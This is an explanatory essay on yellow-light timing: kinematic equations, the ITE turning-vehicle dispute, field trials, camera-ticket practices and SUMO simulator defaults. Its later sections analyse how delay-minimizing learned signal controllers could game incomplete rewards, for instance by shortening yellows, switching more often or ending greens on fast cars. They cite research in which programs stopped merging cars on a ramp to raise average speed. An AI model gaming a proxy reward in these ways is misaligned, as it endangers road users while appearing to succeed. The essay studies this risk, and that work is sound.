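All three columns assume a 1-second reaction and braking at 10 ft/s². They differ only in the speed, the rounding and Maryland's 3.5-second minimum. Maryland uses 8 ft/s² instead where heavy vehicles make up more than 15% of traffic. If the calculated yellow exceeds 6.0 seconds, its engineers add the excess to the red clearance. The longer red clearance delays the cross traffic, but a driver who needed the missing yellow still enters on red.

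British signals show a 3-second yellow at any speed. For a driver who reacts in 1 second, that implies braking at 11 ft/s² from 30 mph and nearly 15 ft/s² from 40 mph. On faster roads, British engineers rely on detectors that hold the green while a fast car is close to the junction. German guidelines set 3 seconds for a limit of 50 km/h, 4 seconds for 60 km/h and 5 seconds for 70 km/h. With the same reaction time, the implied braking falls from about 11 ft/s² at 50 km/h to 8 ft/s² at 70 km/h. Drivers in the two countries are unlikely to differ this much, so the numbers reflect different decisions about how hard a driver should have to brake.

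### The dispute over turning vehicles

The kinematic equation assumes a steady speed, but a driver turning left has to slow down first and so takes longer to reach the line. Gazis and colleagues listed turning vehicles among the cases needing separate treatment, but some later guidance made the problem worse by shortening the yellow for left turns. McGee and colleagues recommended calculating it from the speed limit minus 5 mph, because cars about to turn approach more slowly. For a 45 mph limit, that gives 3.9 seconds, compared with 4.3 for a car going straight at the limit.

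California had no rule setting a minimum yellow for separate turn lanes. Caltrans (2018), the state's transportation department, explained that a subcommittee had put off the question because it lacked time and further study was needed.

Mats Järlström, an electronics engineer in Oregon, campaigned for years to have the equation corrected. Jalopnik's *Yellow Lights Need To Be Longer* recounts how the state fined him for practicing engineering without a license and how he won a free-speech lawsuit over it. In Vice's *Man Fined for Engineering Without a License Was Right All Along*, he also argued that the standard reaction and braking values used in the equation leave out some people who are legally on the road, such as older drivers and drivers of trucks with air brakes.

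ITE was then trying to agree on its first recommended practice for yellow timing. An attempt in the 1980s had failed, and a new committee, which began work in 2007, published drafts in 2015, 2018 and 2019. Järlström and a group of driver advocates and engineers appealed. According to the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented him, a panel of experts heard their testimony in the summer of 2019 and found that ITE should reconsider the equation. The panel concluded that the equation "does not fully cover several dilemma-zone situations" for turning vehicles, but did not propose any timings. About four months later, in January 2020, ITE's board approved the new practice, which included Järlström's extended kinematic equation.

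The equation covers three stretches of the car's path, as Brenneis explains in *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing*. Suppose a driver on a level road approaches a left turn at 45 mph (66 feet per second) and plans to enter the junction at 20 mph. The car's stopping distance at 45 mph is 284 feet. The light turns yellow when the car is exactly that far from the line, and the driver goes ahead with the turn.

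During the 1-second reaction time, the car covers 66 feet. Slowing from 45 to 20 mph at 10 ft/s² then takes 3.67 seconds and another 175 feet. The last 43 feet, at a steady 20 mph, take 1.47 seconds. The driver therefore needs a yellow of about 6.1 seconds. With the 4.3 seconds that the ordinary equation gives for 45 mph, the light would turn red with the car still about 54 feet short of the line.

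If u is the speed at which the car enters the junction, the general formula is:

Y = t + (v − u)/(a + Gg) + u/(2a + 2Gg)

For a driver who does not slow down, u equals v, so the middle term disappears and the ordinary kinematic equation remains. For a turn so tight that the car almost stops before entering, the yellow approaches the full time needed to stop. ITE's version has the same terms but multiplies speeds in miles per hour by 1.47 to convert them to feet per second. The Baltimore summary misprints the slope in the middle term, with 64.4g where ITE has 32.2g. On a 5% downhill, the misprint would add about a second to the yellow in this example.

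The difference grows with approach speed. In ITE's examples for a left turn at 20 mph, the yellow rises from 3.2 to 3.9 seconds when cars approach at 30 mph, and from 4.7 to 6.9 seconds when they approach at 50 mph. Above about 44 mph, the formula gives more than 6 seconds, the longest yellow in the MUTCD's guidance. ITE recommends a cap of 7 seconds for turns.

### Objections and tests

Many state engineers rejected the new equation. Alan Davis, Georgia's state traffic engineer, complained at ITE's 2023 webinar that the new term had gone through neither a ballot nor peer review. He also cited the much longer yellows and the conflict with the MUTCD. A committee of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials had asked ITE to withdraw the guidelines and said it would advise its member states not to adopt them before federal research was complete. Oregon kept its existing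 method. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Clarification of Change Interval Selection* (2022) explains that this was partly because many agencies did not expect the longer yellows to improve safety and worried about how drivers would respond to such a large change.

Some of these objections are about procedure, and a yellow longer than 6 seconds is not wrong just because it exceeds a guideline. The more serious objection is to the extended equation's assumption that a driver about to turn holds full speed until the light changes and for another second while reacting. Cesme and colleagues call this questionable, since engineers believe that most drivers start slowing for a turn well before that. If the driver in the example has already slowed to 35 mph when the yellow begins, the same formula gives 4.7 seconds instead of 6.1.

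Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the assumption with cars in Ann Arbor that broadcast their position and speed ten times a second. Between December 2020 and July 2021, roadside receivers recorded 24,460 trips through the left-turn phases of four junctions on one road. The researchers selected 262 trips in which no other traffic had held the car up. The drivers slowed down before turning, as Järlström had argued, but they started before the critical distance and braked moderately. They were still slowing at the stop line and reached their lowest speed in the middle of the junction.

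The extended equation therefore overestimates the yellow these drivers needed. It also underestimates the red clearance, because the cars crossed the junction more slowly than it assumes. The Michigan team proposed another equation, which generally gave yellows between the ordinary and extended values, and red clearances about half a second longer than the extended equation's.

The data come from one road and mostly show how people approach a turn, not how they react to a yellow. To exclude cars in queues, the researchers dropped every car that sped up before the line, which would have removed any driver who accelerated to beat the light. Still, the results suggest that Järlström was right about the flaw in the old equation, but that his correction makes the yellow longer than typical drivers need. His arithmetic is correct for a driver who arrives at full speed and then brakes for the turn.

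Phoenix tried the 2020 yellows. For *Investigating Road Users' Compliance with Yellow and Clearance Time Intervals*, Wu, Karimpour and Jalali Khalilabadi (2023) used sensors to monitor red-light running at 12 junctions. At some sites the city switched to the full ITE yellow and kept it there. At others it alternated between the old and new yellows every two weeks, or lengthened the yellow in small steps. It left some junctions unchanged for comparison.

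Red-light running fell significantly with the longer yellows, for through traffic and left turns, and stayed lower at the sites that kept them. It did not fall significantly at the comparison sites. Increases of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for through traffic had no clear effect. But at the sites with gradual increases, violations fell significantly before the yellow reached ITE's full value, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the city might not need to adopt the 2020 method in full. For left turns, they recommended using the speed limit minus 5 mph, which gives a shorter yellow.

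That conclusion depends on the city's goal. A count of violations cannot show whether the drivers who stopped had to brake harder than they wanted to, or how many others had no comfortable choice. If a city lengthens the yellow only until violations drop, it may still leave some drivers in a dilemma zone.

The Phoenix city council approved longer yellows in June 2023. The city's transportation director reported 60% less red-light running at three of the junctions, according to KJZZ's *Phoenix intersections are getting longer yellow lights* (2023). The Center for Applied Transportation Sciences' *Investigating Road User's Compliance of Yellow and Clearance Time Intervals* describes a later phase of the research, which compares the ITE yellows with those of McGee and colleagues at 15 more junctions.

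FHWA and 25 state and local agencies have been paying for a larger study, meant to produce a method that agencies can defend. The study's second phase began in September 2023 with a budget of just over $1 million. FHWA's *Transportation Pooled Fund Program Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of 2024 gave preliminary results from connected cars and laser sensors, which suggested that some assumptions in both the ordinary and the extended equations may need to be reexamined.

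By March 2025, according to FHWA's next quarterly report, the researchers had connected-car data from 50 junctions, video of 50 approaches and crash records for 250. They were considering a method that would revise the equation's assumptions and add models of how drivers' stopping decisions and crash risk change with the length of the yellow. FHWA scheduled the final report for fall 2025. That September it released the crash data, from Utah, Florida and Oregon, as the *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study Intersection Summary* (2025). The dataset contains no conclusions about how long a yellow should be.

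### Tickets for a 2.9-second yellow

Most research on changing the length of the yellow has looked at longer yellows, and Cesme and colleagues found no study of the safety effects of a shorter one. Short yellows have still attracted public attention because cities with red-light cameras collect fines from drivers who enter the intersection after the yellow ends.

Chicago's policy was a 3-second yellow on streets with a limit of 30 mph or less. The kinematic equation gives 3.2 seconds at 30 mph, so the policy left drivers no margin. Recorded yellow times can vary slightly from cycle to cycle, and the red-light cameras sometimes logged one just under 3 seconds. While Redflex ran the cameras, violations recorded after these shorter yellows did not lead to tickets. After Xerox took over in early 2014, the city had it accept violations with yellows as short as 2.9 seconds. In October 2014 the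 city's inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, reported that the change had led to about 77,000 tickets, with about $7.7 million in fines. The city agreed to return to the 3.0-second cutoff.

The city had changed which recorded yellows could support a fine, without reprogramming the signals to show a shorter yellow. A car at 30 mph covers only 4.4 feet in a tenth of a second, so most of the ticketed drivers would probably have run the red even with a full 3 seconds. Still, the city had stopped holding itself to its own minimum and fined drivers as a result.

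This required neither a learning system nor an intention to make drivers less safe. Someone comparing 2.9 seconds with 3.0 sees what looks like a rounding error, and can't tell from the figure alone that 3.0 was already below what the equation requires. The city collected more in fines by accepting the lower figure, while the burden was spread over thousands of drivers who had no reason to know that the rule had changed.

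Maryland's formula protects against some of this because it sets a legal minimum yellow at the approaches where a short one could bring in fines. ITE warns against zero-tolerance enforcement of red lights because the calculation depends on so many assumptions about drivers. ITE supports using cameras for safety but not for raising revenue.

### What the number leaves out

Under Maryland's method, a 4.0-second yellow fits a level road with a 35 mph limit and mostly cars, a level road with a 25 mph limit and many trucks, or a road with a 40 mph limit and a 5% uphill slope. If the road's traffic changes, the right yellow may change too, but no one can tell from the number alone which of these conditions it was based on.

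The length of a yellow also doesn't show how much of that time drivers need. For a level road with a 30 mph limit, Maryland's method gives 3.6 seconds, which is rounded up to 4.0. With a 35 mph limit, the yellow is also 4.0 seconds, but rounding adds less than a tenth of a second. An engineer looking for time to save could cut a few tenths of a second from the yellow on the 30 mph road without going below the calculated minimum. The same cut on the 35 mph road would come mostly out of the time allowed for reacting and braking.

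It is also hard to tell from the length of a yellow what percentage of drivers it accommodates. The recommended methods combine the 85th-percentile speed with the average driver's reaction time and braking rate, so the result does not correspond to any particular share of drivers. ITE urges engineers to document how they chose each yellow, and a good record would include the speed data, the braking rate and the reasons for any departure from the formula. Even then, the signal controller receives only the final duration, such as 4.0 seconds.

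## Why would an optimizing controller use up the margin?

A controller that minimizes delay does better with every second it can move from yellow to green. The usual reward has nothing to offset this, such as a penalty for leaving drivers too little time to react and brake. How much of the margin the controller uses up depends on how much delay it saves by turning a second of yellow into green, and on which parts of the timing it can change.

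### What a second of yellow costs

Suppose a junction has two phases and a 60-second cycle. Each phase ends with 5 seconds of yellow and red clearance, which leaves 50 seconds of green. Cutting each 5-second interval to 4 seconds raises the green to 52 seconds and capacity by 4%. If cars leave a queue one every 2 seconds, the busiest lanes of the two phases could together handle 1,500 vehicles an hour before the cut and 1,560 after it. If demand were 1,530 vehicles an hour, the queue would grow by 30 vehicles an hour under the old timing and clear under the new one.

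Less lost time also permits a shorter cycle. Let L be the lost time per cycle and x the share of the cycle that traffic needs as green, added up over the phases. A cycle of C seconds has C − L seconds of green, and traffic needs xC of them, so the shortest workable cycle is:

C = L / (1 − x)

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, give the same formula in terms of vehicle counts. Webster's formula for the cycle with the least delay, which engineers have used since the late 1950s, is longer because it allows for uneven arrivals:

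C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − x)

If traffic needs three quarters of the cycle, cutting the lost time from 10 seconds to 8 shortens Webster's cycle from 80 seconds to 68, so drivers who stop at a red light wait less.

The true gain is smaller, because drivers use part of the yellow. *A journey into the Dilemma Zone with Econolite* (Chakravarty and Mayeda, 2025) cites a study in which almost all drivers within 2 seconds of the stop line kept going. In McGee and colleagues' field data, 82% of drivers 3 seconds away and 44% of those 4 seconds away kept going, so some cars use even the last second of a 4-second yellow. If traffic had been using half of each second removed, the junction would gain about 2% in capacity instead of 4%. The gain from cutting a second of red clearance needs no such reduction, since drivers may not enter on red.

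### What the reward leaves out

Zheng and colleagues use a simple reward, the negative of the total queue length. They prove that, at a simplified junction, minimizing the average queue also minimizes average travel time. Each car adds one to the queue length for every second it waits, so the queue lengths summed over every second equal the total waiting time. Dividing that total by the number of cars gives the average delay.

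They also argue that the controller needs only the current phase and the number of vehicles in each lane. That may be enough to minimize travel time, but the count for a lane with one car is the same whether the car is 2 or 5 seconds from the stop line, so a controller with only this information cannot determine whether the driver has room to stop.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an objective omits something people value. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A person gives a robot an objective that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until it gets as close as possible to the highest score.

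If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something in the objective and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The main theorem shows when this leaves people worse off. It requires that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded. Under that condition, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

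The harm may not appear at once. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that recommends online content optimizes advertising revenue and engagement but not diversity or community well-being. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, so an early test could look like a success.

The first result fits a traffic signal well if the controller can set the length of the yellow. The seconds in a cycle are limited, and the reward increases with green time but doesn't include the time drivers need. If the software allows any yellow from 0 to 6 seconds, the model predicts a yellow of 0 seconds. With a 3-second minimum, it predicts 3 seconds, even on a 45 mph road that needs 4.3. The prediction could fail if short yellows cause delay in the simulator, which depends on how the simulated drivers behave.

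In other respects, the theorem fits traffic signals poorly. A yellow cannot be shorter than zero, so the theorem's unlimited losses do not follow, though having no yellow at all would still be dangerous. A longer yellow does not always benefit people, because drivers adapt to it. The theorem also describes the end point of optimization, but real training may stop well short of the best possible score, and a controller may be able to improve both delay and safety at a badly timed signal before the two conflict.

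Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is for people to revise the objective regularly. In their model, this works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Crash records are slow feedback, since the randomized trial of retimed signals needed three years of them. The other remedy is to hold constant the attributes that the objective omits, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain.

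A substitute reward is safe to optimize if no change in behavior raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a related theorem by Skalse and colleagues about when such substitutes exist. When the range of possible behaviors is rich enough, the only safe substitutes are trivial ones and those equivalent to the true reward. When the set of behaviors is finite, other safe substitutes exist under a mild condition. The finite case is an argument for giving a controller a limited menu of timing plans, but it does not show that delay is a safe substitute for any particular menu.

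### An experiment with merging cars

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable learning programs exploit a flawed reward more. In one simulation, cars from a ramp merged onto a highway without traffic signals. A program drove some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving moved the rest. For each car it drove, the program received the position and speed of that car and of the cars just ahead and behind, then chose the car's acceleration. The researchers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, but the reward used average speed in place of commute time.

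Programs with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while programs with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Highway cars far outnumbered those on the ramp, so the average speed rose when they no longer had to make room, even though the people on the ramp stayed stuck. The switch from merging to stopping came abruptly as the networks grew.

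Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards across traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, and varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. Five of the rewards, including three of the four in traffic, led to worse results on the true objective. In four of those five cases, the behavior changed suddenly. The other four rewards did not lead to worse results, so a flawed reward can cause failure but doesn't always.

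The problem was hard to detect from behavior. The researchers compared the actions of 23 programs trained on the average-speed reward, seven of which they had labeled problematic, with those of a trusted program. Depending on the method, the chance of ranking a problematic program as more suspicious than an acceptable one was 53% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later measured the damage in the same traffic environment. The true reward was the negative of total commute time, so values closer to zero are better.

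| How the controlled cars drove | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Like human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with a penalty for departing from human-like driving | −1.15 |
| Trained on commute time itself | −0.93 |

Training the program on average speed alone produced results about 25 times worse than human-like driving. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that average speed is a reasonable substitute for commute time as long as people drive normally, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so normal driving doesn't show that the relationship fails there. The most successful penalty discouraged the program from reaching situations and taking actions that are rare in human-like driving.

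Delay may be a good measure of signal performance for a similar reason. Engineers have mostly used it to compare signals that people had timed, with the length of the yellow already set by other rules. Low delay could mean something different at a signal whose controller runs it in a way that no engineer would have tried.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained programs to do well under the worst reward that still had a set degree of correlation with the flawed one. Across several environments, including traffic, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. One version assumes that the designers know which quantities matter but not how much weight each deserves. It did worse when the test included a quantity the designers had not listed, and in most signal controllers the list would not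 include drivers' reaction time and braking.

All of this evidence comes from programs that drive cars or do other tasks, so it makes the mechanism plausible for traffic signals but doesn't show how often it occurs there.

### Four ways to use up the margin

Most learned controllers, including the one in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), choose the signal phase but not the length of the yellow. Fixing that length resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding the omitted attribute constant, but the controller still influences how many drivers face a yellow, how fast they are going and how well they can anticipate it.

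*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which covers cases of learning programs exploiting their rewards, distinguishes flawed rewards from environments that are too loosely constrained. Designers can often fix such environments by enforcing constraints "that were previously left implicit". At a traffic signal, the length of the yellow light is only one of the constraints that matter. A controller can use up the margin in at least four ways.

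**Shortening the yellow or red clearance** breaks the timing rule directly, and a controller can do it only if its designers allow it. *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control* (2016) reports a controller that cut average cumulative delay by 82% compared with a simpler one, without any control over the yellow, so large gains do not require a shorter yellow. The paper still proposes letting the controller control the yellow and red, and rewarding it when vehicles slow down and stay out of the junction.

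Designers can also remove the margin themselves. The fixed-time signal used for comparison in *Smart Traffic Signals* (2025) has a 2-second yellow. On a level road, that is long enough for the standard driver only at speeds up to about 14 mph.

A controller can also use up the margin by switching more often. Even if every yellow is long enough, more yellows mean that more drivers must decide whether to stop. *IG-RL* (2020) lets a controller change phase after only 5 seconds of green. FHWA gives 10 to 15 seconds as the typical minimum needed to meet drivers' expectations on major roads with limits above 40 mph, and warns that too short a minimum risks more rear-end crashes. Yet in a simulation study that FHWA cites, delay was lowest with minimum greens under 4 seconds, so optimizing for low delay would tend to reduce the implicit margin in the minimum green.

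Some designers have noticed the problem. *Adaptive Traffic Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets a minimum green time and adds a term to its formula to discourage "sporadic flickers" of the light. But if a switching penalty is one part of a weighted reward, its effect depends on its weight, and Zheng and colleagues found that small changes in such weights can produce very different results.

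**The controller can end the green while fast cars are in the indecision zone.** Suppose a car approaching at 45 mph is 4 seconds from the stop line when the yellow begins. To stop, a driver who reacts in 1 second must brake at 11 ft/s², slightly more than the standard value. If the controller had waited another 2 seconds, the driver would almost certainly have gone through. The decision would have been much easier, even with the same length of yellow.

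**Using an unexpected sequence.** The controller in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2021) learns which phase to show next instead of following a fixed rotation. Zheng and colleagues keep a fixed order, which they describe as common practice because it matches drivers' expectations and can avoid safety issues. If an unfamiliar pattern added, for illustration, half a second to a driver's reaction time, a car at 45 mph would need another 33 feet to stop. Drivers already meet some irregularity, though, because ordinary detector-controlled signals skip phases when nobody is waiting.

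Only shortening the yellow interval breaks the timing rule, so an inspector who timed the yellow would find nothing wrong in the other cases.

### More yellows in an hour

Frequent switching catches more vehicles in the indecision zone. A lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour has one every 6 seconds on average. If the indecision zone is 3 seconds long, it contains an average of 0.5 vehicles when the yellow begins. A 90-second cycle has 40 yellows an hour, so 20 vehicles an hour are caught in the zone. Shortening the cycle to 30 seconds raises this to 60 vehicles an hour, because there are 120 yellows.

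This assumes that cars arrive at random and that the controller ends the green without regard to where they are. FHWA describes an older method of setting green times that also assumes random arrivals, using the Poisson distribution. If there are 0.5 cars in the zone on average, that distribution gives about a 9% chance that two or more are there together, in which case the one in front may stop and the one behind may not.

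| Cycle length | Yellows per hour | Vehicles caught in the zone per hour | Yellows per hour with two or more vehicles in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 40 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 60 s | 60 | 30 | 5.4 |
| 30 s | 120 | 60 | 10.8 |

A short cycle is a realistic choice for a controller that minimizes delay. If cars leave the queue every 2 seconds, the lane in this example needs a third of the cycle as green. If a quiet side street needs another 7% and each cycle has 10 seconds of lost time, Webster's formula gives a cycle of about 33 seconds. In heavy traffic, lost time adds more delay, so a controller that counts delay correctly will switch less often. The incentive to add yellows is therefore strongest when traffic is light.

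The figure of 60 vehicles an hour probably overstates the number of drivers at full speed. With a 30-second cycle, many cars near the line will have just left the queue and will still be moving slowly, so they can stop more easily. Most drivers in the zone also stop or go through without trouble. But the number of yellows does triple, and Bonneson and colleagues' model predicts that a longer cycle would reduce red-light running by 18%, which matches the drop in the number of yellows.

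### Ending the green in a gap

A good optimizer might expose fewer drivers to a difficult yellow than a fixed-time signal, which ends the green on schedule wherever the cars are. A controller with better information could wait until the indecision zone is empty, and engineers already use detectors to do this.

In ordinary detector-based control, each car that passes over a detector restarts a timer called the passage time. If the timer runs out while someone is waiting on another approach, the green ends (a "gap-out"). If cars keep coming, the green ends at a set maximum (a "max-out"), even if a car is in the zone.

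On fast roads, engineers place detectors farther back to protect the indecision zone. A car going 45 mph takes 5.5 seconds to reach the stop line from a detector 363 feet away. A 3-second timer holds the green until the car is 2.5 seconds from the line, where most drivers will go through. A car going 35 mph would still be about 4 seconds away when the timer ran out, in the middle of the zone. This is one reason engineers use several detectors, each with its own timer. Chakravarty and Mayeda, who work for the signal manufacturer Econolite, recommend newer radar and video sensors, which can also account for each vehicle's speed and type.

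The method depends on gaps in the traffic. With random arrivals and 600 vehicles an hour in a lane, a 3-second zone is empty 61% of the time. When four such lanes have green together, all four zones are empty only 14% of the time, and at 1,000 vehicles an hour per lane, less than 4%. The signal will then often reach its maximum green before a gap appears. Chakravarty and Mayeda acknowledge that extending the green eventually becomes impractical, and that drivers must then rely on the yellow and red clearance.

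A learned controller could find such gaps without an explicit safety term, because stopping a car also causes delay. Suppose that stopping a car on the main road delays it by 25 seconds, including the time to slow down and speed up again. If the controller decides every 5 seconds, letting the car through delays each driver waiting on the side street by 5 seconds. Holding the green therefore reduces total delay when three cars are waiting (15 seconds) but increases it when eight are waiting (40 seconds). In the second case, a controller that minimizes delay would end the green in front of the approaching car.

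More frequent decisions would help. A car 4 seconds from the line needs only another 1.5 seconds to reach the point where most drivers go through. Holding the green for that long delays eight waiting drivers by a total of 12 seconds, which is less than the delay from stopping the car. The choice that minimizes delay is then also the safer one, but only until the next car enters the zone.

The counterargument therefore holds when the controller receives the position and speed of approaching cars, can act within a second or so, and there are gaps in traffic for it to use. It fails for controllers that measure only queues or vehicle counts, and it weakens as the side street fills up. Even where it holds, the protection is a by-product of the delay calculation and disappears when enough people are waiting.

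Detector-based control also has an implicit margin. FHWA warns that when the passage time protects the indecision zone, it is tied to the detector layout and engineers should not change it from its design value. FHWA also reports that passage times of about 1 to 4 seconds are generally efficient, with lower values better suited to heavy traffic. An optimizer tuning this setting to reduce delay could therefore shorten it. In the 45 mph example, cutting the timer from 3 seconds to 2 would leave the yellow unchanged but end the green with the car 3.5 seconds from the line, where some drivers stop and others go.

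## Do the simulated drivers that controllers train on need time to react?

Researchers train most signal controllers on simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers react faster or brake harder than real ones, a signal timing that works in training can leave real drivers too little time to stop. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) reports that the most popular simulator for this work is SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), an open-source program that models each vehicle separately. SUMO's drivers need some time to react, but by default that time depends on the length of the simulator's time step.

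### How a simulated car responds to a yellow

According to SUMO's *Traffic Lights*, a car facing a yellow light slows down if it is far from the junction and otherwise drives through. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* adds that a car going too fast to brake always drives on. SUMO's default drivers therefore have a single cutoff, so two cars of the same type, at the same speed and distance, should do the same thing. Real traffic has an indecision zone, where some drivers stop and others continue. In McGee and colleagues' field data, 56% of drivers 4 seconds from the line stopped.

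The cutoff depends on how hard the car can brake. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* gives passenger cars a default deceleration of 4.5 m/s² (14.8 ft/s²), almost 50% higher than the 10 ft/s² used to calculate the standard American yellow light. Only 15% of the drivers who stopped in the field study braked harder than 12.9 ft/s², so a driver braking at SUMO's default rate would have been among the hardest brakers there.

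In an emergency, the simulated car can brake harder than its ordinary rate. Two pages of SUMO's documentation list the default emergency limit as 9 m/s², about nine tenths of the acceleration of gravity, but a third, *Safety*, lists it as equal to the ordinary rate.

If the yellow is too short, a car that drives on because it cannot stop may not have reached the stop line when the light turns red. By default it then brakes hard, and the car behind may run into it. Unless the user changes the threshold, SUMO warns about emergency braking only when a car brakes at its full emergency limit. If that limit is 9 m/s², a stop at 8 m/s² would produce no warning, even though it is more than two and a half times the standard rate.

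In 2022 a user asked the sumo-user mailing list about emergency braking warnings at a signal with 3 seconds of yellow, on a road with a limit of about 50 km/h (*About emergency braking and Traffic Lights*). The reply was that cars there may sometimes have to brake at about 3 m/s², and that the warnings came from vehicles with very low braking rates, around 1.2 m/s². It listed four possible remedies: set the emergency limit to 4.5 m/s² and turn off the warning, let cars drive through on yellow, let them brake harder, or lengthen the yellow. Any of these may do for a study of traffic flow, but in a study of yellow timing the first three would hide the problem, since they leave the signal unchanged.

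SUMO's automatically generated signals also have no all-red phases unless the user asks for them, although real signals often do, according to the documentation. Cross traffic can therefore get a green light while the last car is still in the junction. This rarely causes a simulated crash, because by default drivers never ignore a vehicle already in the junction. SUMO also doesn't check for collisions inside the junction unless the user turns this on.

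SUMO detects rear-end collisions, but they don't necessarily delay traffic. By default, it moves the rear car to the next road on its route, so a crash at the stop line, which would block a real lane, can put that car on the far side of the junction. A controller rewarded only for reducing waiting time would have little reason to avoid such crashes.

### Reaction time and the time step

SUMO updates all vehicles together at fixed intervals, by default once a second. Each car chooses its speed based on the traffic at the previous step, so the documentation treats the step length as the shortest possible reaction time. With the default step, drivers react in about 1 second, which happens to match the American standard.

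A researcher who wants finer motion can shorten the step to 0.1 seconds, but the drivers then react in 0.1 seconds too, unless the researcher also changes a second setting. The documentation's safety page warns that this gives "very low effective reaction times".

The second setting is the action step length, which makes drivers decide less often than the simulator updates. According to SUMO's documentation, this works similarly to a reaction time but is not a "true" one. Suppose the simulator updates every 0.1 seconds and each driver decides once a second. A driver who is due to decide just after the start of yellow responds almost at once, while one who has just decided waits about a second. The average delay is a little over half a second. Hardly any driver takes longer than a second, whereas 15% of the drivers who stopped in the field study took more than 1.33 seconds.

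A third setting, tau, is the time gap that drivers try to keep from the car in front. Its default is 1 second, so it is also easy to mistake for the reaction time, but changing it does not change how quickly drivers respond to a light.

### One approach at 50 km/h

The kinematic equation, Y = t + v/(2a), shows how much these defaults matter. The table compares the driver in the American standard with SUMO's default car at two step lengths, on a level road at 50 km/h (about 31 mph, or 13.9 metres per second).

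| Driver | Reaction time | Braking | Stopping distance | Minimum yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American standard | 1.0 s | 3.05 m/s² | 45.5 m | 3.3 s |
| SUMO default, 1 s step | 1.0 s | 4.5 m/s² | 35.3 m | 2.5 s |
| SUMO default, 0.1 s step | 0.1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 22.8 m | 1.6 s |

These figures are calculated from the documented defaults, not measured in an experiment. They leave out the random variation in SUMO's driving and the 1-metre gap its cars leave before the stop line. Including the gap would add less than a tenth of a second.

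With the shorter step, the simulated driver needs about half as much yellow time as the standard driver. Harder braking accounts for about 0.7 seconds of the difference and faster reaction for 0.9. The braking rate at least describes a vehicle and its driver, whereas the faster reaction results from shortening the step to make the simulation smoother.

At 60 km/h, the default car with a 1-second step needs 2.9 seconds of yellow, while the standard driver needs 3.7. By default, SUMO gives about 95% of passenger cars a desired speed between 80% and 120% of the limit. But the human values in the equation are the same for every car of a given type, so the simulation has no slow-reacting drivers.

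When SUMO generates a signal, it sets the yellow for a driver who brakes more gently than its default cars do. It calculates the yellow from the highest speed on the incoming roads and, according to SUMO's *Further Options*, an assumed minimum braking rate. That rate is 3 m/s² by default, almost exactly the American value, according to a 2024 reply in the sumo-user mailing list's *Emergency braking on red*. The reply, to a user whose simulated bus kept making emergency stops, warned that any vehicle with weaker brakes than the assumed rate "may encounter a dangerously short yellow phase".

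At 50 km/h, the kinematic equation gives a yellow of 3.3 seconds, assuming a 1-second reaction and 3 m/s² of braking, but the simulator's default passenger car needs only 2.5 seconds. If a controller could set the yellow, it could shorten it by 0.8 seconds without making any simulated car brake harder than it normally does.

A penalty for hard braking would not necessarily prevent this. Chen and colleagues mention one learned controller that could set the length of the yellow and was penalized when vehicles braked in an emergency, but such a penalty reflects only how simulated drivers brake. With SUMO's default car and a 0.1-second step, it would do little to keep the yellow above 1.6 seconds on this road.

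### Who is missing from the simulated traffic

Researchers have also built faster simulators for training controllers. Chen and colleagues report that one of them, CityFlow, runs about 20 times as fast as SUMO because it greatly simplifies traffic. They also say that such simulators leave out the differences between vehicles, so the training includes no trucks that need more room to stop than cars do. LightSim, the simulator used for the emergency-vehicle controller described earlier, simplifies further and has no yellow light.

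Most research on learned signals has considered only people in private vehicles. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 160 papers spanning 26 years, of which only three accounted for any other type of vehicle and only one accounted for pedestrians. Yet pedestrians and cyclists benefited most in the randomized trial of retimed signals.

The count is several years old, but recent work can still have the same gap. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, a 2026 study of a junction in Kuwait, uses the real site's layout and traffic counts, but every simulated vehicle is a passenger car with the same characteristics. The drivers follow SUMO's default behavior and always obey the signal. The study lists its uniform drivers among the main reasons results on the street might differ.

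SUMO has options for less perfect drivers. Its vehicle documentation describes one called EIDM, in which drivers misjudge the speed and distance of the car ahead and make errors in their own driving. The default reaction setting is 0.5 seconds, but this is a maximum, because the simulated driver responds faster in critical situations. Real drivers may also brake harder when they have to, but they can't respond faster to a yellow light they haven't noticed.

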